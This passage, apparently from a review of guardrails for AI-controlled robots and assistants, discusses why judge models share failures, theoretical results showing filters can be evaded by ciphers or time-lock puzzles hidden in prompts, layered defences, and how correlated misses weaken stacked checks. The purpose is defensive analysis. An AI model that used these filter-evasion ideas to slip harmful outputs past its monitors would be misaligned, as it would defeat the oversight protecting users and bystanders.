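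A judge that uses the same model as the planner is likely to make many of the same mistakes. If presenting a request as a film scene leads the model to plan something harmful, it may also lead the model to approve the plan. A judge from another company may still share some of these mistakes, because its training data may overlap with the planner's. Kim and colleagues recommend that a guardrail share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the planner, and as little training data as possible.

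Even unrelated models can fail together if they share inputs. If the planner and the judge rely on the same camera, a false sign in front of it reaches both. Images also give an attacker more options than text does. Wang and colleagues note that small changes to an image can mislead a model without a person noticing.

This argument is strong for learned judges, and an operator should treat a published bypass rate as optimistic. It is much weaker for fixed rules about press force or visitor codes, which don't depend on the attacker's wording. To get around them, the attacker would have to steal a valid code or tamper with a sensor, which requires more than an adversarial prompt.

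The setting also affects how much an attacker can practise. A guard at a staffed entrance will notice someone who keeps returning with a new story, but anyone can buy a popular home assistant and experiment on it in private.

### Two theoretical results on filtering

Some researchers argue that filters have limits that engineering cannot remove. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish semantic filters, which judge what an output means, from syntactic filters, which judge its form. They give two results about semantic filters.

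Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can decide correctly for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A filter can also still reject every program that it can't prove safe, although it would then reject some good programs.

The other result concerns disguised text and makes three assumptions:

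- The model can apply any reversible change to its output that the user describes, such as a cipher.
- The user may know how to reverse the change, and the filter has no way of finding out.
- A disguised version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can recover the original.

Some reversible change turns a forbidden text, such as instructions for making a poison, into a permitted sentence, such as "the plumber is here". The sentence might therefore be the instructions in disguise, so the filter has to forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

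The proof is valid, but the third assumption is strict. It treats any sentence that could be a disguise as unacceptable, however unlikely that is. The theorem would not apply to a filter that tolerated a small risk.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on cryptography, mainly the time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. In one version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*.

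For example, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* = 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They can work out that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Squaring ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. If the two primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find them from *n* with an ordinary computer, so anyone who doesn't already know them has to do all the squaring.

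Ball and colleagues first consider filters on prompts. They construct a model for which an attacker can hide a harmful instruction in an innocent-looking request. The request's wording contains a time-lock puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. They assume that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that innocent requests come in many different wordings. They prove similar results, under other assumptions, for models that cooperate with the attacker and for filters that rewrite prompts.

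Their result on outputs is more relevant here. They show that for any model, there is a second model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. Neither the model nor the filter can evaluate the measure of harm, because it depends on solutions to puzzles that take too long for either to solve.

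These proofs show that such models and measures exist, but they are not evidence that any model in use behaves this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their constructions are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on the blockchain platform Ethereum, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw once considered unrealistic.

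Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, which goes further than their theorems. A filter may still work on models or kinds of harm that the theorems don't cover. The researchers say that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful.

### Machine commands compared with text

An actuator accepts only a small set of plain commands, which leaves little room to disguise one. A command in cipher has no effect on a lock, while "open door 2" opens the door even if the user has given those words a private meaning.

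Glukhov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about chatbots limited to a few approved templates, such as a meeting request with blanks for the names and time. A disguised text would get through only if it happened to match a template, which is extremely unlikely. The blanks need their own checks, because someone could put an instruction in the blank for a name.

The cryptographic result on outputs also seems to fit these machines poorly. A choice among four commands carries at most two bits, so sending a 2,048-bit puzzle without free text would take more than 1,000 commands, and a door lock couldn't solve the puzzle anyway. Many physical harms are also easy to detect by calculation, such as a press force above the tool's limit. When it is hard to decide whether opening a door is harmful, the reason is usually a missing fact, which more computing wouldn't supply.

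Home assistants that send messages and models that write code for press controllers are exceptions, because they still produce free text or programs. The theorems are a good reason not to rely on a text filter alone in either case. Owners can also make it possible to disguise a harmful command by accident, for example by linking a lock to a smart plug so that switching the plug also operates the lock.

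Even plain commands that are individually approved can be harmful in combination. Glukhov and colleagues warn that checking every combination of approved outputs could require an unreasonable amount of computation. That is true of the household robot, but an entrance with four fixed commands has only 4¹⁰, or about a million, ten-step sequences. A computer could test them all against a simple rule in seconds, but the test wouldn't show who is standing outside.

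### What other layers add

All four arguments are about a detector working alone, and many researchers reply that it shouldn't. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots need layered guardrails that take context into account, because people can trick them into unsafe actions. The team, from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, includes several developers of RoboGuard.

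Penn Engineering's news article *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists the three lines of defence the researchers propose: explicit rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages, and training data about safety. Hamed Hassani, one of the researchers, says that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end".

The case against relying on a single guardrail is convincing, but the three lines of defense are not equally independent. Instructions and training both work through the model, so an adversarial prompt that misleads the model may defeat both at once. Barez, another member of the team, calls for protection that doesn't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter.

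Removing privileges is probably the most dependable layer, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. Glukhov and colleagues recommend a scheme much like the trust labels for assistants, in which a tool acts only on instructions from its own level of trust or higher. However, an entrance system has to be able to release doors, so some risky actions must remain possible.

Physical limits reduce the damage those actions can do. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a final layer that keeps a robot's movements within set constraints. The layer worked with several kinds of robot model and had only a small effect on their tasks. But the paper describes writing the constraints as demanding, and a speed limit won't stop a robot from putting the wrong thing in a bowl.

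Safety training can make harmful outputs less common. In *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), it cut a robot model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67% in scenes where moving could injure someone. After training, the rate ranged from 0.5% in scenes with a hand in danger to 18% in scenes with a risk of falling. The test counted almost any movement as unsafe, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Judging the result therefore also requires a test of whether the robot can still do its work.

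Training may also protect a robot less than a chatbot. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for medical robots. It also cites evidence that models refuse less reliably when they have to answer in a fixed format. The paper suggests that this could weaken refusals in robot planners, which often have to answer this way, but it doesn't establish by how much.

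Checks at different stages can catch different failures. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that plans to pick up a bag of chips and then crushes it. The plan would pass a check, but a limit on grip force could prevent the damage. The paper also warns that a robot may produce a sensible plan and then act against it.

### Whether the layers fail independently

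The benefit of a second check depends on how often it misses the same attacks as the first. If two checks miss shares *p* and *q* of attacks, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here are the results for two checks that each miss 1% of attacks.

| Correlation between misses | Attacks missed by both |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
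| 0.1 | About 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even a weak correlation between the failures of two checks removes most of the benefit of using both. Multiplying their miss rates is justified only if someone has shown that the failures are independent, and there is little evidence that they are.

Wang and colleagues tested each guardrail alone, so their averages don't show which attacks two guardrails would both miss, but their results for individual attacks allow an estimate. When checking text requests, Llama Guard missed 67.22% of one attack and EMBGuard missed 35.45%. On another attack, Llama Guard missed 14.77% and EMBGuard missed 64.65%. Two guardrails can't both miss more of an attack than the better one misses alone, so across all five attacks the pair would miss at most 23% on average, compared with 33% for EMBGuard alone. If their misses were independent within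 each attack, the pair would miss about 12%.

These guardrails therefore have partly different weaknesses. But if either can stop the robot, their combined false positive rate is at least the higher of their individual rates.

Karne and Balaji found that when harm was only implied, Llama Guard 3 flagged 6% of instructions and the other two classifiers flagged none, so using all three together would still have caught only 6%. All three were developed for chat and were given the same text, so it isn't surprising that they missed the same kind of harm.

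Uchibeke's payment tests are the best evidence for combining checks. Faked approvals worked on some models but not on a fixed policy that ignored the conversation. The policy is only one check, but the result supports combining checks that use different evidence.

Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure shared failure risk. An operator can start by running every layer on the same attacks, including those the first layer blocks. Suppose the judge misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and a second check misses 50. If their failures were independent, about five attacks would get past both. If 40 get past both, the second check catches only 60 of the 100 attacks the judge missed, although it catches 95% of attacks overall. The test attacks should target the whole system, because attacks aimed only at the planner may not reveal weaknesses the checks share.
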